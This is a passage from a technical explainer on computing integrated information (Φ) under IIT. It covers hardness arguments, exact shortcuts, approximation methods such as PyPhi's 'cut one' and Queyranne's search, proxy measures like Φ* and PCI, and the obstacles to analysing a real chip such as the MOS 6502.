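The running times so far are for one method, which tries nearly every candidate, purview and cut. A slow method doesn't prove that a problem is hard. Adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time takes about a million steps, but multiplying 1,000,000 by 1,000,001 and halving the result gives the same sum in two. Proving that a problem is hard requires an argument that covers every possible method, including undiscovered ones.

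One such argument concerns the length of the answer. A complex of six units can have up to 9.2 × 10^18 relations, and a program that prints them all needs at least one step for each. This applies only when the list is that long, and the six-unit ring has just four relations. The argument also doesn't rule out a fast way to calculate Φ, which is a single number. Writing out every digit of Φ could take a long time, because its maximum grows doubly exponentially and the number of digits roughly doubles with each added unit, but a rounded value in scientific notation fits on one line.

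How hard the problem is also depends on the length of its input. PyPhi's running time under IIT 3.0 grows roughly as 53^n, which is about the 5.7th power of 2^n, the number of rows in the transition table. That growth is fairly moderate relative to the table, but nobody could write down the table for 100 units. Systems whose units have few inputs have a much shorter exact description. As Mayner and colleagues explain, PyPhi gives each unit its own small table, with one row for each joint state of the units it reads. If 100 units read three others each, these tables have 800 rows in total, while the full table has about 1.3 × 10^30. The open question is whether a program could compute the answer from the small tables in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the description.

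### Conjectures and proofs

A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would also give one for a huge class of other problems, many of them in scheduling and circuit design, that no one has found a polynomial-time method for despite decades of work. In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectured in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* that approximating Φ is NP-hard, even if each unit reads only a fixed number of others. He had no proof and left the question as a challenge to his readers.

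His conjecture concerns an early version of Φ, which divides the system into two parts, randomizes the influence of each part on the other, and adds up how much the outputs then vary. Aaronson also presumed that calculating this Φ exactly is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a puzzle. He didn't find that interesting, because the measure uses entropy, and calculating entropy exactly is already #P-hard. But he observed that approximating Φ belongs to a class called AM, in which a verifier can check a proposed answer quickly with the help of random questions. AM is thought to be only slightly larger than NP, so approximating Φ is probably not much harder than the problems in NP.

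Aaronson joked that Nature would need to solve an NP-hard problem to decide whether to make a system conscious. IIT doesn't require this, since a cause-effect structure can exist without anyone calculating it. He rejected the theory for reasons unrelated to how hard the calculation is.

There seems to be no published proof that finding the minimum partition, or calculating φ or Φ, is NP-hard for any version of the theory, including IIT 4.0. For the first version of Φ, the minimum partition can be found in polynomial time, but later versions lack the mathematical property this search relies on, according to *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory* (Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi, 2017).

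However, a short argument shows that one step of IIT 4.0 is hard. It starts from maximum 2-satisfiability, a standard NP-hard problem. Given some switches and a list of conditions, each about two switches, such as "X is ON or Y is OFF", the task is to find the setting of the switches that meets as many conditions as possible. The argument turns this problem into a system with one unit for each switch and one for each condition. A condition unit reads its two switches and turns ON with probability 0.9 if they meet the condition and 0.1 if they don't. Each switch unit behaves like a fair coin.

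Suppose all the condition units are ON now. The cause state is the previous state that makes the present state most probable, and each unmet condition makes the present state nine times less probable. The cause state therefore contains the switch setting that meets the most conditions, so any fast method for finding cause states would also solve the puzzle.

This system has no connections from the condition units back to the switch units, so its φ_s is zero and nobody would need its cause state. But adding feedback doesn't make the cause state any easier to find. If the switch units also take input from the condition units, finding the cause state requires two separate searches. One is for earlier states of the condition units that explain the present switches. The other, which is the original problem, is for earlier states of the switches that explain the present conditions.

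Exact values can be hard to compute even when a cause is easy to find. If the condition units are replaced with noiseless OR gates and all of them are again ON, setting every switch to ON would have produced this state, so finding a possible cause is trivial. But φ_c also includes the probability that this cause came before the present state. That probability depends on how many other settings would have produced the same state, and counting them is #P-hard.

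These arguments don't settle whether φ_s itself is hard to calculate, since another method might avoid these steps. They also concern the worst case, and particular systems may have easy answers. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (Mayeux, 2026) proves that every network in one infinite family is a complex.

### Missing wires

The simplest exact shortcuts use the wiring diagram. A candidate is *strongly connected* if influence can travel from every unit to every other. If a candidate isn't strongly connected, some one-way cut severs no wires, so φ_s is zero. The test takes time roughly proportional to the number of units and wires. Mayner and colleagues proved that the shortcut is exact for IIT 3.0, and PyPhi drops candidates that fail the test before it calculates anything else. The requirement carries over to IIT 4.0, according to *System-level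 nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026).

In the six-unit ring, 56 of the 57 candidates with more than one unit fail the test, leaving only the whole ring. The whole ring accounts for 7,896 of the 57 candidates' 16,997 cuts, so dropping 98 per cent of the candidates saves only 54 per cent of the cuts.

This imbalance gets worse in larger systems. In a ring of 100 units where neighbours influence each other in both directions, the only strongly connected candidates with more than one unit are unbroken arcs and the whole ring. There are 9,801 of these, out of about 1.3 × 10^30 candidates. A program could list them quickly, but each of the longer arcs would still have an astronomical number of cuts. In a network where every unit influences every other, the test rules out no candidates.

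Some candidates pass the test but still have a φ_s of zero. *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (2026) gives an IIT 4.0 value of zero for one example, an AND gate paired with an OR gate. Suppose each gate takes input from both gates, and both are ON. The OR gate's own earlier state is enough to turn it ON, so in this state, cutting the wire from the AND gate makes no difference that the calculation would count.

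A similar test applies to mechanisms. Suppose that a mechanism m divides into m₁ and m₂ and its purview into z₁ and z₂, with no wires from m₁ to z₂ or from m₂ to z₁. The probability of the purview state is then a product:

π(z | m) = π(z₁ | m₁) × π(z₂ | m₂)

Separating the two blocks cuts no existing connections, so φ is zero for this purview. φ is also zero if some unit of the purview receives no connection from the mechanism, or if some unit of the mechanism sends no connection to the purview.

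In the ring, each unit influences only the next one, so any larger mechanism or purview splits into blocks. This test therefore rules out all but 12 of the 7,938 pairings of a mechanism with a purview, leaving only the cause and the effect of each single unit. Each remaining pairing has a single cut, so a search that could have taken about 21 million cuts needs only 12. A similar ring of 100 units would need 200.

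Denser wiring weakens the test. In a ring of seven units that each take input from both neighbours, only 169 of the 16,129 pairings on the effect side (about 1 per cent) remain after the test, but they include the one that requires the most computation, with all seven units in both the mechanism and the purview.

Both tests need an accurate list of connections, and Mayner and colleagues warn that an incorrect list can make the output wrong. If the user doesn't supply a list, PyPhi assumes that any unit may affect any other, which takes longer but gives correct results.

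A search can also stop early when it finds a weak cut. If a cut makes no difference, the pairing scores zero. A cut that makes a small difference may also be enough, because the minimum partition has the lowest loss per severed connection and can sever at most |M||Z| connections. Suppose a mechanism of two units already has a purview worth 0.5 ibits, and we are testing another purview of two units. If one cut severs two of the four connections and loses 0.2 ibits, it loses 0.1 per connection. The minimum partition then loses at most 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 ibits, so this purview can't beat the first, and the search can skip its remaining cuts. This saves time only if the search finds a weak cut quickly, and a strongly integrated mechanism may not have one.

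### Symmetry

If swapping some units leaves both the rules of a system and its current state unchanged, the mechanisms it exchanges must have the same φ_d. A program then needs to calculate φ_d for only one of them. The state matters because a ring of identical units loses its rotational symmetry if one unit is ON and the others are OFF.

Most symmetries reduce the number of calculations only slightly compared with its exponential growth. In a ring of 12 identical units, all in the same state, the 4,095 mechanisms fall into 351 groups whose members are rotations of one another, so one calculation per group is enough. But no group can have more than 12 members, so this reduces the number of calculations by at most a factor of 12, while adding four units to the ring multiplies the number of mechanisms by 16. A regular grid of N units has the same problem, since there are at most N ways to shift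 it.

The saving is far greater if all the units are interchangeable. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi used this in their constructed systems, in which every mechanism of a chosen size K guarantees its own next state. For a mechanism of K units with itself as its purview, they proved that only K/2 + 1 partitions (rounded down) could be the minimum. That leaves three partitions to check instead of 2,085 for four units, and five instead of about 2.5 billion for eight units.

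Their proof compares the average loss per severed connection. In these systems, cutting a unit's connection to itself always causes a loss of 1 ibit, the most possible for any connection. Cutting a connection between two different units causes a smaller loss, but that loss grows as the receiving unit loses more of its inputs. A good cut therefore keeps the connections of units to themselves and takes few inputs from any one unit. The best way is to divide the mechanism into two groups and let each group keep its influence on itself. Dividing it into more groups would take more inputs away from the units in the smallest groups. Because the units are interchangeable, only the size of the smaller group matters, which can be any number from 1 to K/2. The only other possibility is to cut a single unit off from the whole purview, which severs the fewest connections of any valid cut.

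All mechanisms of the same size also have the same value, so one calculation per size is enough. For a 12-unit system, the numerical bound on the sum of φ_d takes only 48 partitions. However, this method gives only the effect-side value, and only for mechanisms that are their own purview. Changing a few entries in the transition table could break the symmetry and make the full search necessary again.

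Extreme regularity can also leave no unique minimum partition. Aaronson described a system of n units, each with p possible values for a prime p, that updates by multiplying its state by a fixed matrix. He chose the matrix to make every group of units depend on every other group as much as possible. Under the early measure, every division into two parts then has the same normalized value, 2 log₂ p, so no search is needed, however large n is. But the values before normalization range from 2 log₂ p to n log₂ p, and Aaronson could find no rule for choosing among tied partitions, so Φ was undefined. He got a definite value, (n/2) log₂ p, only by repeating rows of the matrix, which made the system less integrated. IIT 4.0 has a rule for such ties.

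### Adding up relations without listing them

The shortcut that saves the most computation is a closed formula for the sum over relations, found by Albantakis and colleagues. It follows from the definition of φ_r, the value of a relation, which is the number of units in the overlap multiplied by the smallest ratio r = φ_d/u_d among the relation's distinctions. Each unit in the overlap therefore contributes the smallest r, so we can add up the contributions one unit at a time instead of one relation at a time.

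Take one unit in one state, and suppose that k distinctions include it in their cause or effect. Sort their ratios from smallest to largest, r₁ to r_k. The distinction in position i sets the value for every set that contains it and otherwise only distinctions later in the order. There are k − i later distinctions, which form 2^(k−i) sets. One of these is the empty set, which would leave distinction i by itself, so 2^(k−i) − 1 sets remain. The unit's total contribution is therefore

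r₁(2^(k−1) − 1) + r₂(2^(k−2) − 1) + … + r_k(2^0 − 1)

The last term is always zero because the distinction with the largest ratio never sets the value of a relation with others.

As an example, suppose that three distinctions share one unit in one state and nothing else, and that their ratios are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The formula gives 0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Listing the relations gives the same result:

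| Ratios of the distinctions in the relation | Smallest ratio | φ_r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | | 0.5 |

The sum for a whole complex is the total of this calculation over every unit in each of its states, plus the values of the relations that single distinctions have with themselves. Each of these self-relations contributes r multiplied by the number of units that the distinction's cause and effect share in the same state.

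With only three distinctions, the formula hardly saves any work. But the rich six-unit network has 27 distinctions and more than 1.5 million relations, and the formula needs at most 324 terms (27 for each of six units in two states). A ten-unit complex with every possible distinction would need at most 20,460 terms, compared with up to 9 × 10^307 relations. The number of terms still grows exponentially with the number of units, but the doubly exponential growth now affects only the size of the weights. The weights fit into a computer's standard 64-bit number format at ten units, but at eleven they can exceed its limit of about 1.8 × 10^308, and the program has to switch to a format for larger numbers.

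The formula requires all the distinctions but doesn't help find them. Suppose 20 distinctions with equal ratios share a unit. If a search finds only 19, the unit's contribution falls by half, because half of the sets included the missing distinction. If it finds 18, or 90 per cent, the contribution falls to a quarter, so the search can miss three quarters of the sum over relations.

The formula also gives only a total. It doesn't list the Φ-structure, which according to IIT determines the quality of the experience. In the example, a total of 0.5 could also have come from two distinctions with a ratio of 0.5 each, which form one relation instead of four. Anyone with the full list of distinctions can still work out a single relation by checking where its members' causes and effects overlap. In that sense the distinctions are a compressed description of the whole structure, but for a complex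 of 300 units even this description could have 2 × 10^90 entries.

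## How good are the approximations?

The exact shortcuts help most with sparse or symmetrical systems. For densely wired systems of more than about a dozen units, integrated information has to be approximated. Some methods keep the theory's definition of integrated information but try fewer cuts. Others search for the minimum partition with a faster algorithm that may miss it. Most methods for brain recordings replace the definition with a quantity that is easier to estimate.

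### Trying fewer cuts

PyPhi's code for IIT 3.0 has two approximate settings, both off by default. One of them, "cut one", tries only the cuts that sever all the connections into a single unit or all the connections out of it. For n units, this leaves 2n cuts instead of 2^n − 2, or 14 instead of 126 for the ring of seven majority gates. Mayner and colleagues report that analyzing this ring took 0.63 hours with "cut one" and 2.75 hours without it. The time with "cut one" still grew about 14-fold with each gate added from five to seven. At that rate, a ring of ten would take about ten weeks and a ring of twelve about 35 years.

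The "cut one" approximation gives an upper bound on IIT 3.0's Φ for each candidate. Φ is the smallest difference that any cut makes, so leaving out some cuts can't lower the smallest value found. But the approximation can still identify the wrong complex. If two overlapping candidates have exact values of 1.0 and 0.8, and "cut one" returns 1.0 and 1.2, the second is selected even though the first has the higher Φ.

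The other setting, "no new concepts", saves time by ignoring any distinctions (called "concepts" in IIT 3.0) that a cut creates. Mayner and colleagues say that these are rare in many types of systems and that the setting is therefore often accurate. However, its result can be too high or too low, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

Neither setting carries over directly to IIT 4.0. The search for the complex no longer compares structures before and after a cut, so "no new concepts" can't speed it up. The configuration file in PyPhi's repository labels that option as an IIT 3.0 setting. "Cut one" still appears in PyPhi's *Loading a configuration*, which covers the stable release, but not among the settings documented for PyPhi's IIT 4.0 code.

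Restricting an IIT 4.0 search to cuts around single units no longer gives an upper bound on φ_s. The minimum partition is the one with the smallest loss per possible connection, but φ_s is its whole loss. In the six-unit ring of copying units, cutting the input of one unit loses 0.87 ibits over five possible connections, or 0.175 per connection. The minimum partition splits the ring in half and loses 1.75 ibits over 18 possible connections, or 0.097 each. A search limited to one-way cuts around single units would return 0.87 ibits, half the exact value. It could guarantee only that φ_s doesn't exceed 5.2 ibits, three times the exact value. This bound is 0.175 times 30, the most connections a partition could sever.

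### Finding the weakest cut faster

A search can skip most cuts without any error if the loss from a cut is *submodular*. This means that adding a unit to a small set raises the loss by at least as much as adding the same unit to a larger set that contains the small one. For any two sets of units S and T, a submodular loss f satisfies

f(S) + f(T) ≥ f(S ∪ T) + f(S ∩ T)

Hidaka and Oizumi (2017), in *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss*, used this property to find the best division of a system into two parts. Their loss is the mutual information between the parts, which measures how much the state of one part reveals about the state of the other. The search method, which the mathematician Maurice Queyranne published in 1998, has four steps:

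1. Start a line with any unit. Keep adding the unit u that makes f(line with u) − f(u) smallest, until all the units are in the line.
2. Take the last two units, t and u. Queyranne proved that, of all the cuts that separate t from u, none loses less than cutting u off from everything else. Record the loss from that cut.
3. Any better cut must keep t and u together, so merge them into a single unit.
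4. Repeat with the smaller system until only one merged unit remains, and choose the smallest recorded loss.

As an example, let the loss be the total strength of the links that a cut severs, which is also submodular. Four units have links of strength 5 between A and B, 4 between C and D, 2 between B and C, and 1 between A and D. With this loss, the first step adds whichever unit has the strongest links to the line so far. Starting from A gives the order A, B, C, D. Cutting off D loses 4 + 1 = 5, and C and D then merge. The next order is A, B, CD. Cutting off CD loses 2 + 1 = 3, and B merges with CD. The last cut separates A from the rest and loses 6. The best cut therefore separates AB from CD, with a loss of 3, and trying all seven two-part cuts confirms this.

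For N units, Queyranne's method records N − 1 cuts and evaluates the loss on the order of N³ times. Hidaka and Oizumi checked it against an exhaustive search for up to 16 variables, and the two always agreed. For 40 variables, they estimate that an exhaustive search would take 123 days, compared with about a second for Queyranne's method. With 1,000 variables, the method took about 2.7 hours.

Kitazono and colleagues then tested the method on stochastic interaction and geometric integrated information, two non-submodular measures from later versions of the theory. In simulated systems of 14 units, it found the minimum partition in every trial for stochastic interaction. For geometric integrated information, it did so in every trial with randomly connected systems and in 97 per cent of trials with systems made of two separate blocks. In the failed trials, the errors in the value were small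 but the partitions were badly wrong, because the method cut off a single unit instead of splitting the system into its two blocks.

For larger systems, Kitazono and colleagues compared Queyranne's method with a random search that moves between partitions and favours those with a low loss. The two methods agreed in all trials, which used 50 units for stochastic interaction and 20 for geometric integrated information. They also agreed on 15 one-minute, 64-channel recordings from a monkey's brain, where Queyranne's method needed 87,423 evaluations and an exhaustive search would have needed about 9 × 10^18. Because the two searches work so differently, their agreement is good evidence that both found the minimum, but neither search guarantees it.

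None of these tests used φ_s, and the method's guarantee doesn't extend to it. Dividing by the number of possible connections is enough to break submodularity in the six-unit ring. Let S be units A, B and C, and let T be units C, D and E. Each set has a loss of 0.097 per connection, so the left side of the inequality is 0.194. Their union has five units and their intersection has one, each with a loss of 0.175, so the right side is 0.35 and the inequality fails. Kitazono and colleagues similarly warn that the normalization in IIT 2.0 makes even mutual information lose submodularity.

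IIT 4.0 also allows partitions into more than two parts. Hidaka and Oizumi extended the method to k parts, but the number of evaluations then grows as N^(3(k−1)), or N⁶ for three parts. Even a fast search for the minimum partition handles only one candidate system at a time. A system of 64 units has about 1.8 × 10^19 candidates, so finding its complex would need a second shortcut for searching among them.

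Other searches use the correlations between units to decide which cuts to try. Toker and Sommer's *Information Integration In Large Brain Networks* (2017) groups units by spectral clustering, a standard way of finding tightly connected clusters in a network. It then calculates geometric integrated information only for the resulting partitions and keeps the lowest value. Kitazono and colleagues caution that the clustering criterion may differ greatly from Φ in some cases. For example, two units that copy the same outside signal are strongly correlated without influencing each other, so clustering would tend to keep them together even where a cut between them loses nothing. Hidaka and Oizumi say that the graph-based search in Tegmark's *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (2016) also finds only an approximate minimum.

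### Measures for recorded signals

Stochastic interaction and geometric integrated information are computed from the observed joint distribution of a system's present and next states, whereas IIT computes φ_s from interventions. Each measure compares the observed distribution with the closest one in which the two parts lack certain interactions. Mutual information removes every dependence between the parts. Stochastic interaction removes the influence of each part on the other's next state and any remaining correlation between their next states. Geometric integrated information removes only the influence of each part on the other's next state, which brings it closest to IIT's concern with cause and effect.

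If the signals follow a Gaussian distribution, stochastic interaction across a cut between parts A and B has a simple formula:

½ log₂ ( |Σ_A| |Σ_B| / |Σ| )

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors in predicting the system's next state from its whole present state. Σ_A and Σ_B are the corresponding matrices when each part's next state is predicted from that part's present state alone. The bars stand for determinants, which measure the overall spread of the errors. Suppose two variables each become 0.8 times the other's last value, plus independent noise with variance 1. Prediction from the whole leaves an error variance of 1 for each variable. A variable's present value doesn't help predict its own next value, so prediction from the part leaves an error variance equal to the variable's full variance, 2.78. Stochastic interaction is then log₂ 2.78, or 1.47 bits.

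Stochastic interaction can be positive even when two variables don't interact. If each variable is only fresh noise at each step, and the correlation between their noise is 0.8, stochastic interaction is 0.74 bits. Geometric integrated information is correctly zero here, but it is much slower to calculate because finding the closest distribution requires numerical optimization. When influence runs only from one part to the other, stochastic interaction can be positive, whereas φ_s is zero.

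*Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data* (Barrett and Seth, 2011) introduced two of the first measures of this kind, because the IIT 2.0 measure applied only to systems with discrete states. One approach takes the information that the whole system's present carries about its future and subtracts the information that each part's present carries about its own future. Tegmark notes that the result can be negative. For example, if two units always match and never change, but are equally likely to be ON or OFF, the whole carries 1 bit and so does each part, so the result is 1 − 2 = −1 bit. Barrett and Seth conclude that their findings challenge theories that give such quantities a physical meaning.

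Tegmark counted 420 ways to define a measure of integrated information, combining five ways to separate the parts, 12 choices of distributions to compare and seven ways to compare them. Only a handful met his minimum requirements.

Another measure, Φ* ("phi star"), is based on how well an observer could infer the system's past from its present. It is the information the observer loses by using a model that treats the system's parts as independent. Φ* works for both ON/OFF units and continuous signals such as EEG.

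Each of these measures gives one number for a whole system, averaged over its states, so they resemble φ_s more than Φ. They leave out the distinctions and relations, which even a perfect estimate of φ_s wouldn't provide.

Researchers who work with patients use a different substitute for Φ, the *perturbational complexity index* (PCI). They apply a magnetic pulse to the cortex and record the electrical response with EEG. They mark where and when the response stands out from the background in a table of zeros and ones, then compress the table. If the response stays local or is the same everywhere, the table compresses well and PCI is low. PCI is high only when the response is widespread and varied. This reflects the idea behind Φ, as described in *Measuring the Complexity of Consciousness*, that complexity comes from integration and differentiation together.

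PCI uses an intervention, which brings it closer to IIT than measures of spontaneous activity are. But it doesn't involve a transition table, a partition or a search for a complex, and it doesn't identify distinctions or relations. Tegmark reports that it correctly predicted who was conscious in a sample that included people who were awake, dreaming, in deep sleep, sedated or locked in. This is evidence that PCI tracks consciousness in human brains, but we can't tell how closely it tracks Φ, because nobody has calculated Φ for a brain.

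Hernández-Espinosa, Zenil and colleagues also use compression in *Estimations of Integrated Information Based on Algorithmic Complexity and Dynamic Querying* (2019). They reason that if the parts of a system are well integrated, each part can help to describe the others, so a short program can reproduce the system's behaviour. Their method feeds the system inputs, looks for simple rules that account for the outputs, and measures how perturbations change the length of the program. No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program. Researchers can find upper bounds on it, but these do not bound the error in Φ.

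### Tests against exact values

The most direct test of these methods is in Nilsen, Juel and Marshall's *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* (2019). They generated 2,032 random networks of three to six ON/OFF units and calculated IIT 3.0's exact Φ in 61,224 states. The units had no noise, and each turned ON if its inputs, weighted by 1, 0 or −1, added up to at least 1. For measures that need recorded data, they ran each network from every possible state.

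The table gives the main correlations with exact Φ. The first column of numbers compares values state by state. The second uses each network's highest Φ across its states, because most of the substitute measures give only one value per network. The first four rows are ordinary correlations, and the others are rank correlations, which depend only on how well a measure orders the networks.

| Method | State by state | Highest Φ of the network |
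|---|---|---|
| "Cut one" | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| "No new concepts" | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Treat the whole network as the complex | 0.936 | 0.977 |
| The same, after removing units that can't belong | 0.955 | 0.987 |
| Φ from IIT 2.0 | 0.622 | 0.838 |
| Number of states the network can reach | none | 0.827 |
| Φ* | none | 0.816 |
| Lempel–Ziv complexity (how poorly the activity compresses) | none | 0.722 |
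| Stochastic interaction | none | 0.537 |
| Mutual information | none | 0.306 |

The methods in the first four rows stay close to the definition and predict Φ very well, but they still need the full transition table, and their running time grows exponentially. Nilsen and colleagues conclude that these methods make only slightly larger networks feasible. Calculating Φ in just a few states reduces the computation a little more. The highest Φ from five random states had a correlation of 0.859 with the true maximum, and using 15 states raised this to 0.893.

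The substitute measures are much faster to compute, but part of their apparent success comes from easy cases. Many of the networks had a maximum Φ of exactly 0, usually because they weren't integrated, or exactly 1, typically because they contained a simple one-way loop. When Nilsen and colleagues removed both groups, the correlation fell from 0.827 to 0.703 for the number of reachable states, from 0.816 to 0.698 for Φ* and from 0.722 to 0.616 for Lempel–Ziv complexity. Some networks also had a high Φ* but a low Φ.

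For most of the substitute measures, exact Φ values varied more as the measure rose. A low score therefore made a high Φ unlikely, but Φ was hard to predict from a high score. One possible reason is that Φ* and similar measures cut the links between parts in both directions, so they can give a high value to a feed-forward network, whose Φ is zero under IIT 3.0's one-way cuts.

*Measuring Integrated Information* (Mediano, Seth and Barrett, 2018) compared six measures with one another, instead of with exact Φ, on networks of eight units with Gaussian noise. No two measures agreed consistently across all the analyses. A researcher who finds high integrated information with one of these measures could therefore get a different result with another.

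### From six units to thousands

Nilsen and colleagues treat agreement in small networks as a minimum requirement for any measure used to test IIT. They say it is uncertain whether their results extend to larger systems, and there are several reasons to doubt that they do.

The small networks made the test easier for "cut one". With three units, every one-way cut into two parts isolates a single unit, so the approximation can't be wrong. With six units, it still covers 12 of the 62 cuts, or 19 per cent, but with 20 units it covers only 40 of about a million. Larger systems can also contain large groups of units with few links between them, somewhat like the two halves of a brain. The least damaging cut may then run between the groups, and "cut one" doesn't test such cuts.

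Treating the whole network as the complex has a similar weakness. It works when most of the units belong to one complex, which is likely in a small, densely connected network. But the eight-unit network that Marshall and colleagues analysed has three complexes, none of which is the whole network. Mistaking the whole network for a complex means describing a subject that, according to IIT 4.0, doesn't exist.

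The range of possible values is another problem for the substitute measures. For N ON/OFF units, stochastic interaction can't exceed N bits. The six-unit ring and the rich six-unit network from Albantakis and colleagues have Φ values of 7.65 and 11,452 ibits, but their stochastic interaction must be between 0 and 6 bits. It might still rank the two networks correctly, but estimating how far apart their Φ values are would require a rule for converting one scale to the other. That rule would have to be checked against exact Φ values, which are available only for small systems.

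The comparison with exact values also used IIT 3.0, whose Φ does not include relations. *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2026) calculates IIT 3.0's Φ, IIT 4.0's Φ and φ_s separately, so a measure that approximates one of these well would have to be tested again on each of the others.

### Estimating the distinctions and relations

No method seems to estimate the sum over relations with a known error for systems too large for exact calculation. No published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to sample distinctions, train a neural network to predict Φ, or build an approximate Φ-structure and test it against exact IIT 4.0 values. *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (April 2026) addresses the different problem of how to measure integration across a given partition.

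In principle, one could estimate the sum over distinctions by picking mechanisms at random, calculating φ_d for each, and multiplying the average by the total number of mechanisms. But each φ_d requires a separate search over purviews, and in a complex of 20 units a single mechanism has about a million possible cause purviews and as many possible effect purviews.

Relations are harder to sample because most of them involve many distinctions. If a sample includes each distinction with probability one half, a relation among 20 distinctions has about a one-in-a-million chance of being fully included. Multiplying its value by a million would make the estimate correct on average, but nearly every sample would give an estimate far too low, and a few would give one far too high.

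The closed formula for the sum over relations avoids this problem, but it is very sensitive to missing distinctions. Suppose 1,000 distinctions share a unit in one state. A sampling method that estimates that number to within 1 per cent could be off by ten, which would change the unit's contribution by a factor of 2^10, or about 1,000. Such a method might estimate the number of digits in Φ reasonably well, but not Φ itself. The formula also gives the most weight to the weakest distinctions, which a search that stops at some minimum φ_d would discard.

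A partial search can still give a reliable lower bound on Φ. If the complex is known and the φ_d values of some of its distinctions have been computed exactly, those values and the values of the relations among those distinctions add up to no more than Φ, because no term is negative. The proven upper bounds are so high, even for ten units, that the range of possible values remains very wide.

A neural network that predicts Φ would have to be trained on systems small enough for Φ to be calculated exactly. Its error could be measured on other small systems, but beyond about a dozen units there would be no exact values to compare its predictions with.

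## What would a full calculation on a real chip require?

Every method so far, exact or approximate, starts from a list of units and their transition probabilities. A real chip doesn't come with such a list. Researchers would have to find out how its parts affect one another, then determine which parts count as units and over which time steps. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi say that computing exact values of Φ isn't feasible for realistic systems, in part because it is difficult to obtain a transition probability matrix at the right grain and because the calculation requires searching over possible grains and possible complexes.

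The MOS 6502, an eight-bit processor from 1975 used in the Apple II home computer, is a good test case because it is small. The usual count is 3,510 transistors, or 4,528 including those that act only as resistors. A current AI processor has on the order of 100 billion.

### The causal model

Suppose we treat each of the 3,510 transistors as a unit that is ON when it conducts and OFF when it doesn't. The full table then has 2^3510 rows, or about 4 × 10^1056. An experimenter who knew nothing else about the chip would have to test every state.

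A circuit diagram removes most of this work. Whether a transistor conducts depends mainly on the voltage of one wire, and usually only a few other transistors can change that voltage. If each transistor depended on three others, small tables like PyPhi's would have 28,080 rows in total for the whole chip. A transistor controlled by a shared line can require a much larger table. If 30 transistors can drive the line, the table has about a billion rows, although a short rule can often replace it.

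Engineers can also intervene on real chips. Many modern designs link their memory cells into a chain for factory testing. The tester loads a chosen state through the chain, runs the chip for one clock cycle and reads out the new state, which is the kind of experiment IIT requires. Nobody has a comparable wiring diagram of a human brain, and no instrument can set all its neurons to a chosen state.

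The diagram still simplifies the chip's physics. It treats voltages as high or low, though they vary continuously. It usually omits the small influence that a switching wire has on its neighbours, and the dip in supply voltage when many transistors switch at once. These influences can run against the direction of the signals, so a part of the circuit that is purely feed-forward in the diagram, with a φ_s of exactly zero, may have a tiny positive φ_s on the real chip. The shortcuts based on missing wires would then no longer be exact. A dip in supply voltage could also make several transistors switch together within one time step, contrary to IIT's assumption that units update independently.

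The 6502 also holds some values as electric charge on wires that nothing is currently driving. This charge leaks away, which is why the original chip has a minimum clock speed. So whether a transistor stays ON can depend on how long ago its wire was last charged, which the present ON/OFF states don't record.

IIT requires probabilities even for states that the designers tried to rule out, such as a memory cell whose two outputs are both ON when they should always be opposites. Transistors also have smaller parts, and ideally the theory would start from the smallest units that anyone can observe and manipulate. Albantakis and colleagues accept that in practice a causal model will be incomplete and use larger units.

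### Units and time steps

Finding the grain with the highest φ_s in a chip means comparing atoms, transistors, gates and larger circuits, over time steps from less than a nanosecond to a clock cycle or more. Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues (2016), in *Can the macro beat the micro?*, compared integrated information across grains under an earlier version of the theory. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic units*, explained how to make this comparison in IIT 4.0.

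Their method starts from *micro units*, the finest that anyone can observe and manipulate, each with exactly two states. A *macro unit* combines several micro units, several time steps, or both. Defining one takes four choices:

- which micro units belong to it
- how many micro time steps make up one of its own
- which sequences of its members' states count as ON and which as OFF (the *mapping*)
- which background units may carry its influence to other units during a longer time step

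No micro unit can be used in two macro units of the same system, because its causal power would then count twice. A macro unit must also have exactly two states. Marshall and colleagues argue that with a third state, the macro unit would be credited with causal power that belongs to its parts.

A group of units can form a macro unit only if its φ_s is above zero and above that of any system that could be built from just some of its members. In one example, each unit has a φ_s of 0.024 ibits alone, but two units joined by very weak links have 0.005 together, so they can't form a macro unit. They can if the links are much stronger. Without this rule, a researcher could build an integrated system out of parts that hardly interact. The group's φ_s doesn't have to exceed that of larger groups that contain it, because the group is only a part of a possible subject.

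The units that engineers use may therefore not qualify as macro units. In an adder, signals run only from the inputs to the outputs, so its φ_s is zero at the grain of single gates and single steps, and its gates can't form one macro unit. A memory cell made of two gates that hold each other's state is more likely to qualify.

Once the macro units are defined, the method calculates new TPMs for them. It replaces with noise any connection that would let the members of one macro unit transmit another's influence. It then calculates the probabilities of whole sequences of micro states, averages over the background, and adds up the probabilities of sequences that count as the same macro state. Finally, it calculates φ_s in the usual way.

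In the smallest example, two units, A and B, each turn ON with probability 0.95 if both were ON one step earlier, and with probability 0.05 or 0.06 otherwise. Both are OFF now. Together they have a φ_s of only 0.005 ibits, but each alone has zero, so the pair qualifies as a macro unit. The best mapping makes it ON only when A and B are both ON. Once OFF, it stays OFF with probability 0.9972, and once ON, it stays ON with probability 0.95², or about 0.90. Its φ_s comes from the cause side:

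0.9109 × log₂(0.9972 / 0.5473) = 0.788 ibits

Here 0.9109 is the probability that the macro unit was already OFF one step earlier, and 0.5473 is the probability of OFF averaged over both earlier states. The result is nearly 160 times the φ_s of A and B as separate units. In an example with four units, φ_s rises from at most 0.044 ibits at the micro level to 1.004 ibits for a pair of macro units. In another with eight units, it rises from 0.135 to 1.118 ibits. A low φ_s for transistors or gates therefore doesn't show that φ_s is low at every grain.

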